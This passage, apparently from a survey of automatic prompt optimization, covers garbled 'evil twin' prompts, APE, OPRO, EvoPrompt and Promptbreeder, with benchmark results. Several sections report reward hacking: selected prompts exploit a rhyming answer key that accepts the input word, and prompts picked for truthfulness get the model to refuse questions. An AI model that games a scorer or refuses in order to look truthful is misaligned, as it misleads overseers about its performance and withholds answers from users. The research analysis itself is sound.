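
### Why readability disappears

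AutoPrompt and RLPrompt both score a prompt only by the target model's answers. Readability doesn't break ties, and an unreadable prompt beats a readable one if it scores even slightly better. Almost all of the $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible five-token strings are unreadable, so a search that doesn't score readability will nearly always end on one of them, even if the score doesn't favour nonsense.

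Searching one token at a time makes unreadable prompts more likely. Turning one good sentence into another usually takes several changes, and the versions in between are ungrammatical. A program that accepts any improvement can end on one of those versions if it scores well, without ever reaching the second sentence. Fixing the length in advance adds clutter, because the program has to fill every position.

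A fluency requirement can't raise the best available score, because it only removes candidates. It could still help a limited search find high-scoring prompts and, separately, help prompts work on new examples. Without the requirement, prompts are readable only if whatever writes them produces readable text. RLPrompt used a language model trained on ordinary text to write its prompts, but training on the reward made the model stop writing that way. Methods that don't change the optimizer model's weights get fluent prompts almost automatically.

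### Inside the models

If the target model treated a garbled prompt as a misspelling of a sensible one, the two should activate much the same parts of the network. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared three kinds of prompt on factual questions in two OPT models in *Unnatural language processing*. On the larger model, which has 1.3 billion weights, prompts written by people scored 28.8%, discrete prompts from AutoPrompt 46.1% and soft prompts 58.0%. For one question type, "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" scored higher than "belongs to the continent of".

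They then recorded which of the network's internal units each prompt activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. Units typical of human prompts responded to ordinary words such as "does" and "really". Units typical of AutoPrompt's strings responded more to programming terms, fragments and odd symbols, and units typical of soft prompts responded more to punctuation and code. Kervadec and colleagues conclude that the models have a separate route for unnatural input, which arose as a side effect of training. Running AutoPrompt on untrained copies of the network gave 0% in nearly every case, so the strings depend on something the model has learned. But the difference between discrete and human prompts was smaller in the larger model, and the study covered only one model family.

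Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for unreadable strings that imitate a particular readable prompt. They took a prompt $p^{*}$, collected 100 answers to it from a model called Vicuna, and searched for a string $p$ that made those same answers as likely as possible. The distance between the two prompts is

$$d(p^{*}\,\Vert\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim P(\cdot \mid p^{*})}\big[\log P(a \mid p^{*}) - \log P(a \mid p)\big]$$

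The distance between two prompts is zero when any given answer is equally likely from either one. The search method, a relative of AutoPrompt, considers swaps at all positions in each round. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", it found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", at a distance of 3.7. After reading the 100 answers, GPT-4 guessed that the prompt was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which is much more readable but has a distance of 19.4.

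The twins also worked on models not used in the search. GPT-4 judged whether each response answered the original prompt, and gave the top mark to 75 of 100 responses from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself, 54 from Claude 3 Sonnet and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. Vicuna got 71. These figures are less surprising given that the search began from GPT-4's readable guesses. Some surviving words, such as "aerate soil", may come from those guesses, and any capable model could use them. Answering the original prompt is also a much looser standard than giving the same distribution of answers.

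Among the Pythia models, which differ only in size, twins transferred well from large models to small ones but poorly from small to large. RLPrompt had found the opposite. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so it isn't safe to assume that prompts transfer better in either direction.

Melamed and colleagues expected that a twin would not need all its tokens. But when they replaced each token in turn with a marker for unknown text, this disturbed the twins more than it disturbed ordinary prompts. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues got a more mixed result with gentler tests in *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024). They searched for ten-token strings that made a model produce one exact short continuation, and found 208 for their main model, Pythia-6.9B. They could delete at least one token from 73% of these strings without changing the continuation. The deleted tokens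 resemble VanArsdale's riders, the phrases that spread on a successful chain letter without helping it, but they were there because the program had to fill ten positions.

About three quarters of the remaining tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Some were fillers with hundreds of unrelated substitutes, and others were keywords with a few related ones, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The last token was the hardest to replace, and it usually formed a natural transition to the continuation. Occasionally a swap changed the output in a sensible way. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one garbled string changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada.

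Ordinary text behaved much the same. The researchers could delete 61% of the tokens from Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation, and the last token mattered most there too. Shuffling the tokens ruined both kinds of prompt, so neither is just a set of keywords.

*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) examined the make-up of such strings in 17 open models. The researchers removed each token in turn and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. Nouns made up the largest share of tokens at almost every level of influence, but the most influential token was often a punctuation mark. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", a small model trained on children's stories had a twin that began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ended with a full stop. Removing that full stop changed the model's behaviour about six times as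 much as removing "Bee", the next most influential token. Natural prompts also relied on nouns and punctuation, but the twins' words were rarer in the training text. The researchers suggest that a model learns less about rare tokens, which may give them a stronger effect during the search, but they didn't test this.

A simple classifier could tell twins from natural prompts by the model's internal activity, which agrees with Kervadec and colleagues' findings. But switching off the features that best separated the two kinds disrupted natural prompts about as much as twins in most layers. So the activity differs, but there is little sign of a self-contained circuit that only garbled text depends on.

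### How far meaning matters

These findings show that a prompt can work without being a readable instruction. They also suggest that reading a prompt is an unreliable way to judge it. The words nearest a soft prompt's vectors can describe the wrong task, and a clear paraphrase can differ more in effect from the original than a garbled string does. Meaning may still matter, since many successful strings contain words about the subject, and at least some word changes produce a matching change in the answer. A discrete prompt can therefore work partly through the meanings of its individual words, even if they don't form a meaningful sentence. The evidence is weaker for soft prompts, because the words near a vector may indicate what it does or may be there by chance.

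Most of this evidence comes from old or small models. The studies of soft prompts used T5 and GPT-2, RLPrompt used RoBERTa and GPT-2, and the finding of separate routes comes from OPT. All of these models date from 2022 or earlier. The findings on the make-up of optimized strings are supported by tests on the newer Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, but only in versions with up to 3 billion weights. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 3 appear only in the transfer test and are far behind the leading models of late 2026.

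Training a model to follow instructions may also affect these results, as Kervadec and colleagues warned. In the one instruction-trained model that Rakotonirina and colleagues examined, only 27% of the strings contained a token they could delete, compared with 60% to 86% in the other models. They add that newer models respond well to plain language, which largely removes the original reason for using such strings on ordinary tasks.

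## Language models write the candidates: APE and OPRO, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 researchers began to let a language model write whole candidate prompts. The model's weights stayed fixed during the search, so it kept writing ordinary sentences, and nearly every candidate was readable even before scoring, unlike the garbled strings from AutoPrompt and RLPrompt. The scoring gave no credit for clear wording, so a readable prompt could score highest for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

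The two best-known methods of this period are Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) and Optimization by Prompting (OPRO). Their results come from models far weaker than those of late 2026, and the phrases they made famous now have much less effect.

### Guessing the instruction from examples

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced APE, which needs no seed prompt and starts from a few pairs of inputs and correct outputs. The optimizer model receives a text that begins "I gave a friend an instruction and five inputs", continues with the pairs, and breaks off after "The instruction was". The natural continuation is a guess at the instruction. For the shop, a few messages paired with "delivery" or "billing" might produce "Name the department that should handle this message."

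The program collects many such guesses, 50 by default, and scores them on a small random set of examples. Low scorers drop out, and the remaining candidates face more examples until one wins. Zhou and colleagues tried two scoring rules. Execution accuracy is the share of right answers. The other rule, log probability, gives partial credit. For a prompt $p$, an input $x$ and a correct answer $y$, it is

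$$s_{\log} = \log P(y \mid p, x)$$

Suppose the correct answer is "billing". Under one prompt, the target model gives "billing" a probability of 0.4 and "delivery" 0.6, and under another it gives "billing" only 0.01. Both prompts score 0 on execution accuracy, but their log probabilities are −0.9 and −4.6, which shows that the first prompt is closer. Zhou and colleagues expected this finer signal to help, but when they compared the two rules on 24 tasks, execution accuracy tracked test accuracy better, and they made it the default.

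APE can also create new candidates from its top prompts by prompting the optimizer model to "Generate a variation of the following instruction while keeping the semantic meaning." This raised the average quality of the candidates for about three rounds, but the best candidate tended to stay the same. Zhou and colleagues therefore left this step out by default, so standard APE selects prompts without evolving them.

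Zhou and colleagues tested APE on 24 simple language tasks, such as forming plurals and finding antonyms, with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. APE's prompts matched or beat instructions written by people on all 24, if scores up to one point lower count as matching. The average over the middle half of the results was 81.0% for APE and 74.9% for people. With earlier settings, APE had reached human level on only 19 tasks. The researchers then found better settings and reran the other five, and APE still scored below people on three of those.

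On 21 harder tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, APE beat the standard human prompt on 13, tied on four and lost on four. Scores are scaled so that 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 to a human expert. The largest gain was in counting objects, from 2 to 44. The largest loss was on a task about humorous misspellings of film and band names, from 1.3 to −14.7.

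Many winning prompts still contain traces of the story used to generate them. The best instruction for writing numbers as words was 'probably something like "Convert this number to words."' The words "probably something like" are left over from the imaginary friend's instruction and presumably do nothing useful. They survived because they were attached to a good instruction, much like the riders VanArsdale found on successful chain letters.

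A fluent model can still write an instruction that makes little sense. The original GPT-3, which was not trained to follow instructions, wrote a prompt for rating film reviews that begins by asking for a reaction to the film *Julie & Julia* and then runs on into labelled reviews. The prompt scored 91% on GPT-3 itself, probably because of the labelled reviews. Prompts selected on InstructGPT lost much of their advantage on GPT-3, and vice versa.

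### Rhymes and refusals

One of the 24 tasks was to write a word that rhymes with the input. Zhou and colleagues print five instructions that APE selected for it. Only one calls for a rhyme, and it scored 55%. The other four call for a function that capitalizes a word, or its first letter, and scored 99% or 100%. The answer key accepted any rhyming word, including the input itself, so a target model that returned "Sing" for "sing" got full marks.

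This is reward hacking, but nothing suggests that the optimizer model was looking for a loophole. It probably guessed the wrong instruction from a handful of pairs such as "sing" and "ring". The program could not tell a wrong instruction that exploited the answer key from a good one. The problem became visible when the researchers placed examples of real rhymes before the question. The four capitalizing prompts fell to between 3% and 39%, while the prompt that asked for a rhyme scored 61%.

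The second case, on honesty, uses TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions meant to elicit common falsehoods. Zhou and colleagues used 100 of them for selection and kept 717 for testing. InstructGPT wrote 200 candidate instructions, and two other models, trained to imitate human ratings, judged whether each answer was true and informative. The researchers then chose the top ten instructions separately for truth, for informativeness and for answers that were both.

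The ten instructions chosen for truth mostly allowed the target model not to answer. Some banned questions about politics, religion or personal opinion, and others told it to decline by saying it had no comment. The judge rated 88% to 95% of the resulting answers true, but only 22% to 35% were informative, and 17% to 23% were both. The instructions chosen for answers that were both true and informative asked for short, specific answers or described the target model as an artificial intelligence created to answer questions. With these, 37% to 44% of answers were both, compared with about 30% for a prompt from the benchmark's creators, which Zhou and colleagues admit was not a carefully chosen baseline.

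The refusals contained no false statements, so their truth scores were accurate, but the scores didn't measure whether the refusals answered the question. Held-out examples can't reveal a fault in the evaluator when the same evaluator scores them. The refusing prompts did just as well on held-out questions, and the capitalizing prompts scored almost perfectly on new words.

### Learning from a list of past scores

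APE never gives its optimizer model the scores of the instructions it wrote. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, which includes them in the meta-prompt. The meta-prompt lists the 20 best instructions found so far with their scores, in ascending order. It also contains three sample questions with their answers and asks for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. At each step, the program runs the meta-prompt eight times to get up to eight new instructions, scores them, adds them to the list and drops the weakest. The search ends when the optimizer model stops finding improvements or the program reaches a limit, usually 200 steps.

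OPRO's optimizer model can identify what the high-scoring prompts have in common and write a new prompt in the same style, without being asked to paraphrase. In tests with other models, listing the prompts from lowest to highest score worked better than descending or random order, possibly because a model gives more weight to text near the end of its prompt. Showing the scores also worked better than showing only the ranking.

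The main test was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems with 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions. OPRO scored candidates on a fixed 3.5% of the training questions, about 260. The optimizer was a version of Google's PaLM 2-L trained to follow instructions, and the target model was PaLM 2-L without that training. The run started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the training questions. "Let's break it down!" reached 71.3% at step 4, and "Let's do the math!" reached 78.2% at step 6. The famous winner, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", appeared at step 107 and scored 80.2%.

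The list of past scores seems to have helped, because when the optimizer model wrote 50 instructions at once, outside the loop, none beat the starting instruction. The winning prompt also beat "Let's think step by step" by about ten points on each of two other sets of mathematics problems. Promptbreeder, an evolutionary method published the same month, reported a higher score on GSM8K.

The best prompts reflect the writing habits of the optimizer models. With PaLM 2-L as the target, the best prompt from the model's own untuned version was "Break this down.", which scored 79.9%. The best from GPT-4 begins "Let's combine our numerical command and clear thinking" and scored 74.5%. For each pairing of optimizer and target model, Yang and colleagues list the instruction with the highest test score, so these figures are probably slightly too high. The scores of the "deep breath" prompt and "Break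 this down." differ by about four test questions.

### When near-synonyms score differently

"Let's think step by step" came from Kojima and colleagues, who found in 2022 that it greatly improved a model's answers to mathematics problems. Zhou and colleagues had tried to improve on it with APE. They had InstructGPT solve problems with Kojima's phrase, kept the correct solutions, and searched for an opening, beginning with "Let's", that made those solutions as probable as possible. The winner was "Let's work this out in a step by step way", followed by the reason "to be sure we have the right answer". Yang and colleagues then tested the same prompt on PaLM 2-L and on text-bison, a related model that had been trained to follow instructions. These are the percentages of GSM8K test questions that each model got right:

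| Prompt | InstructGPT | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No instruction | 10.4 | 34.0 | 56.8 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 40.7 | 71.8 | 64.4 |
| APE's "work this out" prompt | 43.0 | 58.8 | 65.6 |
| "Take a deep breath..." | not tested | 80.2 | not tested |

APE's prompt scored 2.3 points higher than Kojima's on InstructGPT and 13 points lower on PaLM 2-L. With 1,319 questions, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of less than two points, so chance doesn't explain the 13-point gap, although it explains many smaller gaps on smaller test sets. Other pairs gave equally strange results. On PaLM 2-L, "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines that sentence with Kojima's, scored only 49.4%.

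So the program was selecting a particular string for its effect on a particular model. "Break this down." did almost as well as the winner without any calming words, so the winner's score doesn't support the idea that such words help a model think. The position of the prompt may explain some of the sensitivity to wording. PaLM 2-L had not been trained to follow instructions, so Yang and colleagues put the sentence at the start of its answer and let it continue. The prompt's effect therefore depended on the kind of text that tends to follow such a sentence. An invitation to work together may lead into a conversation more often than into a worked solution, but nobody tested this. On text-bison, which received the prompt before the question, the two "step by step" prompts differed by only 1.2 points.

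The gaps also weaken inheritance from one round to the next. A paraphrase keeps its parent's meaning but may score lower, which would help explain why APE gained so little from resampling. Similar prompts still tended to score similarly, with large exceptions. Yang and colleagues describe how, after one very good instruction entered the list, the optimizer model wrote more like it, and the average score of all eight candidates rose a few steps later.

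### Retests in 2024

Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024), in *Revisiting OPRO*, repeated the GSM8K experiment with weaker models, using the same model as both optimizer and target. They ran 100 steps and compared the result with "Let's think step by step", alone and with two worked examples:

| Model | "Let's think step by step" | The same with two examples | OPRO | OPRO's winning prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
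| LLaMA-2-7B | 24.3 | 24.9 | 29.8 | "The correlation is present" |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5 | 38.1 | 32.1 | "Using the provided information, we can find the solution" |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 32.8 | 37.2 | 31.2 | "Let's think about" |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 39.4 | 48.7 | 28.0 | "The correlation is present" |
| Gemini Pro | 71.3 | 69.7 | 76.9 | a long sentence about precision in school mathematics |

"The correlation is present" has nothing to do with school mathematics, yet on the smallest model it beat both alternatives by about five points. It may have been a good opening for that model, as a garbled string can be. On the 70B model, the same phrase was more than 11 points worse than Kojima's. There the loop failed to find a better prompt that fits in five words, most likely because the optimizer model never wrote anything like it, and selection can only choose among the candidates it is given. In a separate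 test, the researchers gave LLaMA-2-13B a list of earlier attempts and their errors and asked it to improve the two numbers that define a straight line. In the example they print, it replied that its gradient descent algorithm wasn't working.

The results depended heavily on the wording of the meta-prompt, which a person had to write. With four versions of the meta-prompt's instructions, OPRO's result on LLaMA-2-13B ranged from 10.4% to 31.2%, and one of the winning prompts was "Congratulations! You're a math genius!" The method therefore moved some of the manual work from the prompt to the meta-prompt. It was also slow, taking 21 hours for search and evaluation on Gemini Pro, compared with four for Kojima's phrase. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) also found that OPRO's benefit varied widely between models, and recommended testing whether a model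 can do the optimizer's job before relying on it.

*Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods using GPT-4 to write the prompts, with the same starting prompts and search budget for each. On four BIG-Bench tasks, APE's undirected paraphrasing generally beat OPRO. The paper suggests that the optimizer model may not work out from a list of scores what makes a prompt good. However, these runs had only ten steps, and OPRO's own run needed more than 100 to find its best prompt. *Strings from the Library of Babel* (2023) argues that randomly sampled strings are a strong baseline for this kind of search. If so, much of the benefit comes from trying many candidates and keeping the best, and less from the optimizer model's understanding of the task.

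### The same phrases on newer models

Most newer models work through a problem without being told to. *Short-Path Prompting in LLMs* (2025) found that Qwen and Llama models scored about the same on rewritten GSM8K questions with and without "Let's think step by step". Asking for only the final answer lowered their accuracy, to below 10% on problems that take six steps. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which can fill in the positions of a text out of order. When the prompt specified only the format of the final answer, 96% of the responses still contained reasoning. The median length was 277 tokens, and asking for step-by-step thinking raised it only to 284.

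The gain in accuracy has shrunk accordingly. Kojima's phrase was worth 30 points on InstructGPT and 38 on PaLM 2-L. On GPT-4o, *FOR-Prompting* (2025) measured 92% with a single plain prompt and 94% with a step-by-step one, on 500 questions. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) reports 94.0% without an instruction and 96.4% with the phrase for GPT-5 on nearly the whole GSM8K test set. The model identifier in that paper carries a date ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it isn't clear which model produced the answers. The paper also tested a stricter prompt that forbade outside common sense, which beat the step-by-step prompt by four points on GPT-4o but did no better than no instruction on the model labeled GPT-5.

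Worked examples, which had helped the small models in 2024, can now lower accuracy. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that Mathstral, a model specialized in mathematics, scored at most 74.2% with worked examples, 83.8% with the question alone and 86.1% with a step-by-step instruction added. *GSM-SEM* (2026) found almost no difference across nine models, with 89.6% for eight worked examples and 89.9% for none, but it used only 100 questions.

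The phrase "take a deep breath" seems to have contributed little even to the answers of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. In *Think or Step-by-Step?*, Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025) removed or replaced each word of several well-known prompts and counted how often the answers changed. On two sets of mathematics problems, "step-by-step" was the only word in OPRO's winning prompt with a statistically significant effect. Changing it altered about 34% of the answers on the harder set and 7% on GSM8K. An altered answer can be better or worse, and in one of their examples, deleting "step-by-step" improved accuracy.

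Meanwhile, people had begun to use the phrase in their own prompts. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024) includes "Take a deep breath and think carefully" in a list of optional closing lines, alongside "This will be fun!" and "I really need your help!"

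## Evolving populations of prompts: EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder, 2023

APE's gains from paraphrasing its best instructions levelled off after about three rounds. On six tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that the extra rounds helped slightly where APE's first batch had done worse than human instructions, and hardly at all elsewhere. Paraphrases of a few winners resemble one another, so the evaluator has less variety to choose from with each round.

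In September 2023, two groups tried to fix this by keeping a population of different prompts that all supply material for new ones. Both used mutation, which changes one parent prompt, and crossover, which combines material from two or more. Both used a language model to do the mutation.

### EvoPrompt

Evolutionary algorithms usually work on strings of numbers or symbols and change each element separately, which would wreck a sentence. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*, described the operations in words instead and had GPT-3.5 follow the description. A run starts with ten prompts, some written by people and some generated as variations. In the version based on a genetic algorithm, the program draws two parents at random. If prompt $i$ scores $s_i$ on the validation set, its chance of being drawn is

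$$p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j} s_j}$$

The optimizer model then merges the parents and rewrites the result. For the shop, this might produce:

- Parent 1: "Decide which team should handle this customer message."
- Parent 2: "Read the message carefully and name its main topic in one word."
- After crossover: "Read the customer message carefully and name the team that should handle it in one word."
- After mutation: "Study what the customer wrote and give the responsible team as a single word."

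The program writes ten children, pools them with the ten parents and keeps the best ten of the twenty. Most of the selection happens in this last step, because a prompt that scores 75% becomes a parent only about 7% more often than one that scores 70%. When Guo and colleagues chose parents without regard to score, results fell by only 1.2 points on a set of film reviews and 0.1 on text simplification.

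A second version of EvoPrompt imitates differential evolution, a method for optimizing lists of numbers. Differential evolution makes a new list $y = a + F(b - c)$ by adding a scaled difference between two existing lists to a third. In EvoPrompt, the optimizer model finds where two prompts differ, rewrites only those parts, combines them with the best prompt so far, and crosses the result with a fourth prompt. The resulting prompt replaces the fourth only if it scores higher.

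This method keeps any wording that the first two prompts share, on the theory that surviving prompts share the wording that works. This seems to help, since accuracy on one task fell from 75.6% to 69.9% when the optimizer model could rewrite everything. But prompts can also share wording because they descend from the same ancestor, as many chain letters shared the story of Gene Welch, and the method keeps that wording whether or not it helps.

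The 31 test datasets comprised seven classification tasks, one summarization task, one simplification task, and 22 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-Bench. The target model was Alpaca-7b, a small open model, for the classification figures below and GPT-3.5 for the reasoning figures.

| Prompts | Classification, average accuracy | Reasoning, average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
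| Written by people | 71.07 | 71.49 |
| APE | 73.80 | 71.85 |
| EvoPrompt, genetic algorithm | 76.25 | 74.18 |
| EvoPrompt, differential evolution | 77.05 | 75.03 |

The reasoning column slightly favors EvoPrompt, which searched for a separate prompt for each task, whereas the APE row uses one prompt that Zhou and colleagues had found on other problems. Guo and colleagues also selected prompts using 50 examples from the test set. The classification gains came mostly from tasks where the human prompt was very poor. On customer reviews, the best EvoPrompt average only matched the human prompt's 91.4%. On classifying sentences as subjective or objective, accuracy rose from 49.75%, no better than chance, to 75.55%.

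Several of the winning prompts describe the wrong task. For sorting questions by the kind of answer they need, the best prompt was an instruction to answer them "in a way that is understandable for non-native English speakers". It scored 68.0%, compared with 50.6% for a correct description of the task. For choosing the funniest misspelling of a film or band name, the best prompt began "Break down a math task into smaller sections".

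These prompts could succeed because other text in the input specified the task. For classification, Guo and colleagues put one labelled example per category before each question. For reasoning, they supplied a task description and three worked examples, and started the search on every task from the same ten general-purpose prompts. The evolved sentence therefore didn't have to describe the task, and one that described it wrongly could still score well.

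### Promptbreeder's units and tournaments

EvoPrompt's instructions for mutation and crossover are fixed. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), a system from Google DeepMind, also evolves the instructions for rewriting prompts. Its population has 50 units, each usually made of two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. The task-prompts instruct the target model, first to work through the question and then to use that work to reach a final answer. The mutation-prompt is an instruction for rewriting them, such as "Make a variant of the prompt." PaLM 2-L served as both target and optimizer.

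If $P$ is a task-prompt, $M$ a mutation-prompt and $+$ joins two texts, the rules for rewriting them are

$$P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M + P), \qquad M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M)$$

$H$ is a fixed sentence, "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". The optimizer model follows a mutation-prompt to rewrite task-prompts, and it follows $H$ to rewrite mutation-prompts.

A person supplies a short problem description, which for school mathematics was "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral." To create the first population, the program joins this description to one of 56 mutation-prompts and one of 39 "thinking styles", which are general hints such as "Let's think step by step." The varied results included an instruction to draw a diagram of the problem and another that read "Do NOT use words to write your answer."

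Promptbreeder selects units by binary tournament. The program draws two units, scores each by the share of questions it answers correctly in a random batch of 100 from the training set, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. Each generation pairs off all 50 units, and runs typically lasted 20 to 30 generations. A mediocre unit can survive by being paired with a worse one, so variety should last longer than if the program kept only the top scorers. When a run still got stuck, Fernando and colleagues had other remedies, such as lowering the fitness of units that resembled many others or putting random characters in front of the optimizer model's input.

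### The mutation operators

Each time a unit reproduces, the program picks one operator at random, with equal probability. Fernando and colleagues count nine operators, while Zhuravlev, Khairullin and colleagues (2025), in *ReflectivePrompt*, count ten, apparently because they treat crossover and the shuffling of worked examples separately. The last column shows how often each operator produced offspring that scored higher than the parent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

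| Operator | What the optimizer model receives | Offspring beat parent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restart | The problem description and "A list of 100 hints:" | 12% (with the next row) |
| Ordinary mutation | The mutation-prompt and a task-prompt | 12% (with the previous row) |
| List | The population's task-prompts in random order, without near-duplicates | 10.7% |
| Ranked list | The same list from worst to best | 12.7% |
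| Lineage | The unit's ancestors that were once the best in the population | 26% |
| New mutation-prompt | The problem description and a thinking style | 42% |
| Revised mutation-prompt | $H$ and the current mutation-prompt | 23% |
| Working backwards | Correct solutions, with a request to guess the instruction | 6.3% |
| Crossover and shuffling | Nothing; the program swaps in a task-prompt from another unit or replaces worked examples | not reported |

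After either of the two operators that change the mutation-prompt, the optimizer model immediately applies the new mutation-prompt to a task-prompt. The percentages are a rough guide, because if the program scored parent and offspring on different batches, even an exact copy of the parent would often beat it by luck, and an operator that changes little could look effective.

The program lists the prompts from worst to best but deliberately tells the optimizer model that they run from best to worst, because when the order was described correctly, the new prompts were too similar to the last entry. The program also leaves out the scores, because in early trials the optimizer model didn't understand them and copied entries from the list. In OPRO's experiments, showing scores had helped.

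The restart operator ignores existing task-prompts. The program gives the optimizer model the problem description, has it begin a list of hints, and uses the first hint as the new task-prompt. Fernando and colleagues included the operator in case the population drifted away from the task. They had seen that feeding a model's output back to it with no other context could make the text derail or keep repeating the same kind of thing.

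The operator adds new prompts that are close to the original task, but it doesn't remove prompts that have drifted from it. The new prompts still have to win tournaments on the same scores as the others, so whether a drifted prompt survives still depends on the evaluator.

### Scores and ablations

On GSM8K, Promptbreeder's best prompt scored 83.9%, compared with 80.2% for OPRO's "deep breath" prompt. This 3.7-point lead is less certain than it looks because the OPRO figure comes from OPRO's own researchers, and the two groups' results for another prompt differ by 19 points. Fernando and colleagues report 77.9% for APE's "work this out" prompt on PaLM 2-L, whereas OPRO's researchers measured 58.8% on a model of the same name. The two groups must have differed in model version, prompt position or answer checking.

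The comparisons that Fernando and colleagues ran themselves are more reliable. On AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, Promptbreeder scored 62.2%, and the best of the three other prompts they tested on PaLM 2-L scored 45.7%. On a hate speech recognition task, it scored 89%, compared with 80% for a one-line prompt written by a person.

Promptbreeder tested which parts mattered by removing one component at a time from small runs with ten units and 200 evaluations. Nearly every removal lowered the scores. The largest loss came from starting with the bare problem description instead of varied rewordings of it. The rewording happens only once, at the start, and doesn't involve the system improving how it improves prompts. On GSM8K, however, runs did better when every unit started with the same mutation-prompt than when the program drew them at random.

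A second test used hate speech again, but with the uninformative description "Solve the Problem". The full system still reached 81.6%. Without the operator that works backwards from correct solutions, it fell to 64.6%, because the optimizer model had few other ways to learn what the task was. Removing the varied starting prompts, the varied mutation-prompts and the evolution of mutation-prompts together gave 68.7%. Restoring only the evolution of mutation-prompts, Promptbreeder's most original feature, raised that to 70.4%, a gain one tenth the size of the 17-point loss from removing the backwards operator.

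### What evolved

The winning prompt on GSM8K was "SOLUTION", followed by a stray quotation mark. PaLM 2-L had not been trained to follow instructions, so it probably responded to the word as a heading, like the one before a worked answer in a textbook. A similarly short prompt, "Break this down.", had done well in OPRO's tests.

Evolution on the same mathematics problems also produced a list of examination rules, numbered from III, that included "You should write your answer in full sentences and in words". A stranger winning pair, for simple addition and subtraction, combined a sensible first prompt about choosing the right operation with the second prompt "You know what's cool? A million dollars." The pair scored 87.8%.

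The longest prompts were a pair for the hate speech task, where the instruction has to define something. The first prompt lists signs of hate speech, such as dehumanizing words or calls for a group's removal, and then defines hate speech again under a stray number 7. The second adds steps for identifying the target and weighing the context, and ends by saying that humorous or satirical speech may not count. Nobody had asked for this exemption. Fernando and colleagues measured only the pair as a whole, so the exemption may have helped on the training examples or may have survived only because it appeared alongside clauses that did.

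A mistake in the problem description also survived selection. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, had been given the description for multiple-choice mathematics. The winning pair of task-prompts still describes every question as a "math word problem", yet it scored 85.4%, the best of the methods tested. The target model could presumably infer the task from the questions themselves, so the error reduced accuracy too little for selection to remove it.

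When units also carried worked examples, the task-prompts often turned into nonsense. One winning pair of task-prompts for addition and subtraction was "The mutant" and "mutant", words that probably leaked from the template the program uses to request a mutation. One of that unit's worked examples, a sum about seashells, opens with instructions for a video game in which a mutant chases the player. The program had kept it because the final answer was right. Fernando and colleagues explain that the worked examples largely determined fitness in these runs. The task-prompts were therefore free to drift, as biological traits are when they barely affect survival.

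Promptbreeder found the same loophole as APE in the rhyming task, where the answer key accepts the input itself. It scored 100% with a winning unit whose worked examples answer "night" with "night" and "add" with "add".

### Selecting mutation-prompts through their offspring

The evaluator never scores a mutation-prompt, which stays in the population only if the task-prompts in its unit win tournaments. Each win copies the mutation-prompt along with the task-prompts, sometimes in altered form. A mutation-prompt that produces good task-prompts should spread, because its unit's descendants will win more often. Fernando and colleagues connect this to the evolution of evolvability, in which selection can favour organisms whose offspring vary in useful ways.

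This indirect selection is weak. A unit can win because of task-prompts produced with an earlier mutation-prompt, so its current one survives without having contributed. Only three of the operators in the table use the unit's existing mutation-prompt, so many descendants win or lose without testing it. A few dozen generations also leave little time for a small advantage to show.

The mutation-prompts that did best on GSM8K fit this picture. The top one, "Please summarise and improve the following instruction", improved the task-prompt 24% of the times the program applied it. It is the researchers' own sentence $H$ with a different spelling. The second, at 18%, was a request to simplify the instruction by breaking it into separate sentences, and may be new. The third, at 16%, was about explaining the instruction to a child, and was almost word for word one of the researchers' 56 starting mutation-prompts.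 Selection at this level seems mostly to have picked out human-written sentences that already worked.

Fernando and colleagues note a limit on Promptbreeder's self-improvement, which is that it can invent new ways to write prompts but not new ways to judge them. People still choose the evaluator. Even so, selection among mutation-prompts can favour any trait that helps a mutation-prompt's own lineage, which makes it a natural place to look for effects that nobody chose to score.

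### What later systems kept

Later work mostly kept the language model as the mutation operator and often kept the population. *GAAPO* (2025), by Sécheresse, Guilbert-Ly and Villedieu de Torcy, generates new prompts in fixed proportions. Random mutations produce 40%, methods that learn from errors and from past scores produce 20% each, and the rest come from crossover and from adding labelled examples. It does not evolve mutation-prompts. Its crossover is cruder than EvoPrompt's because it joins the first half of one prompt to the second half of another.

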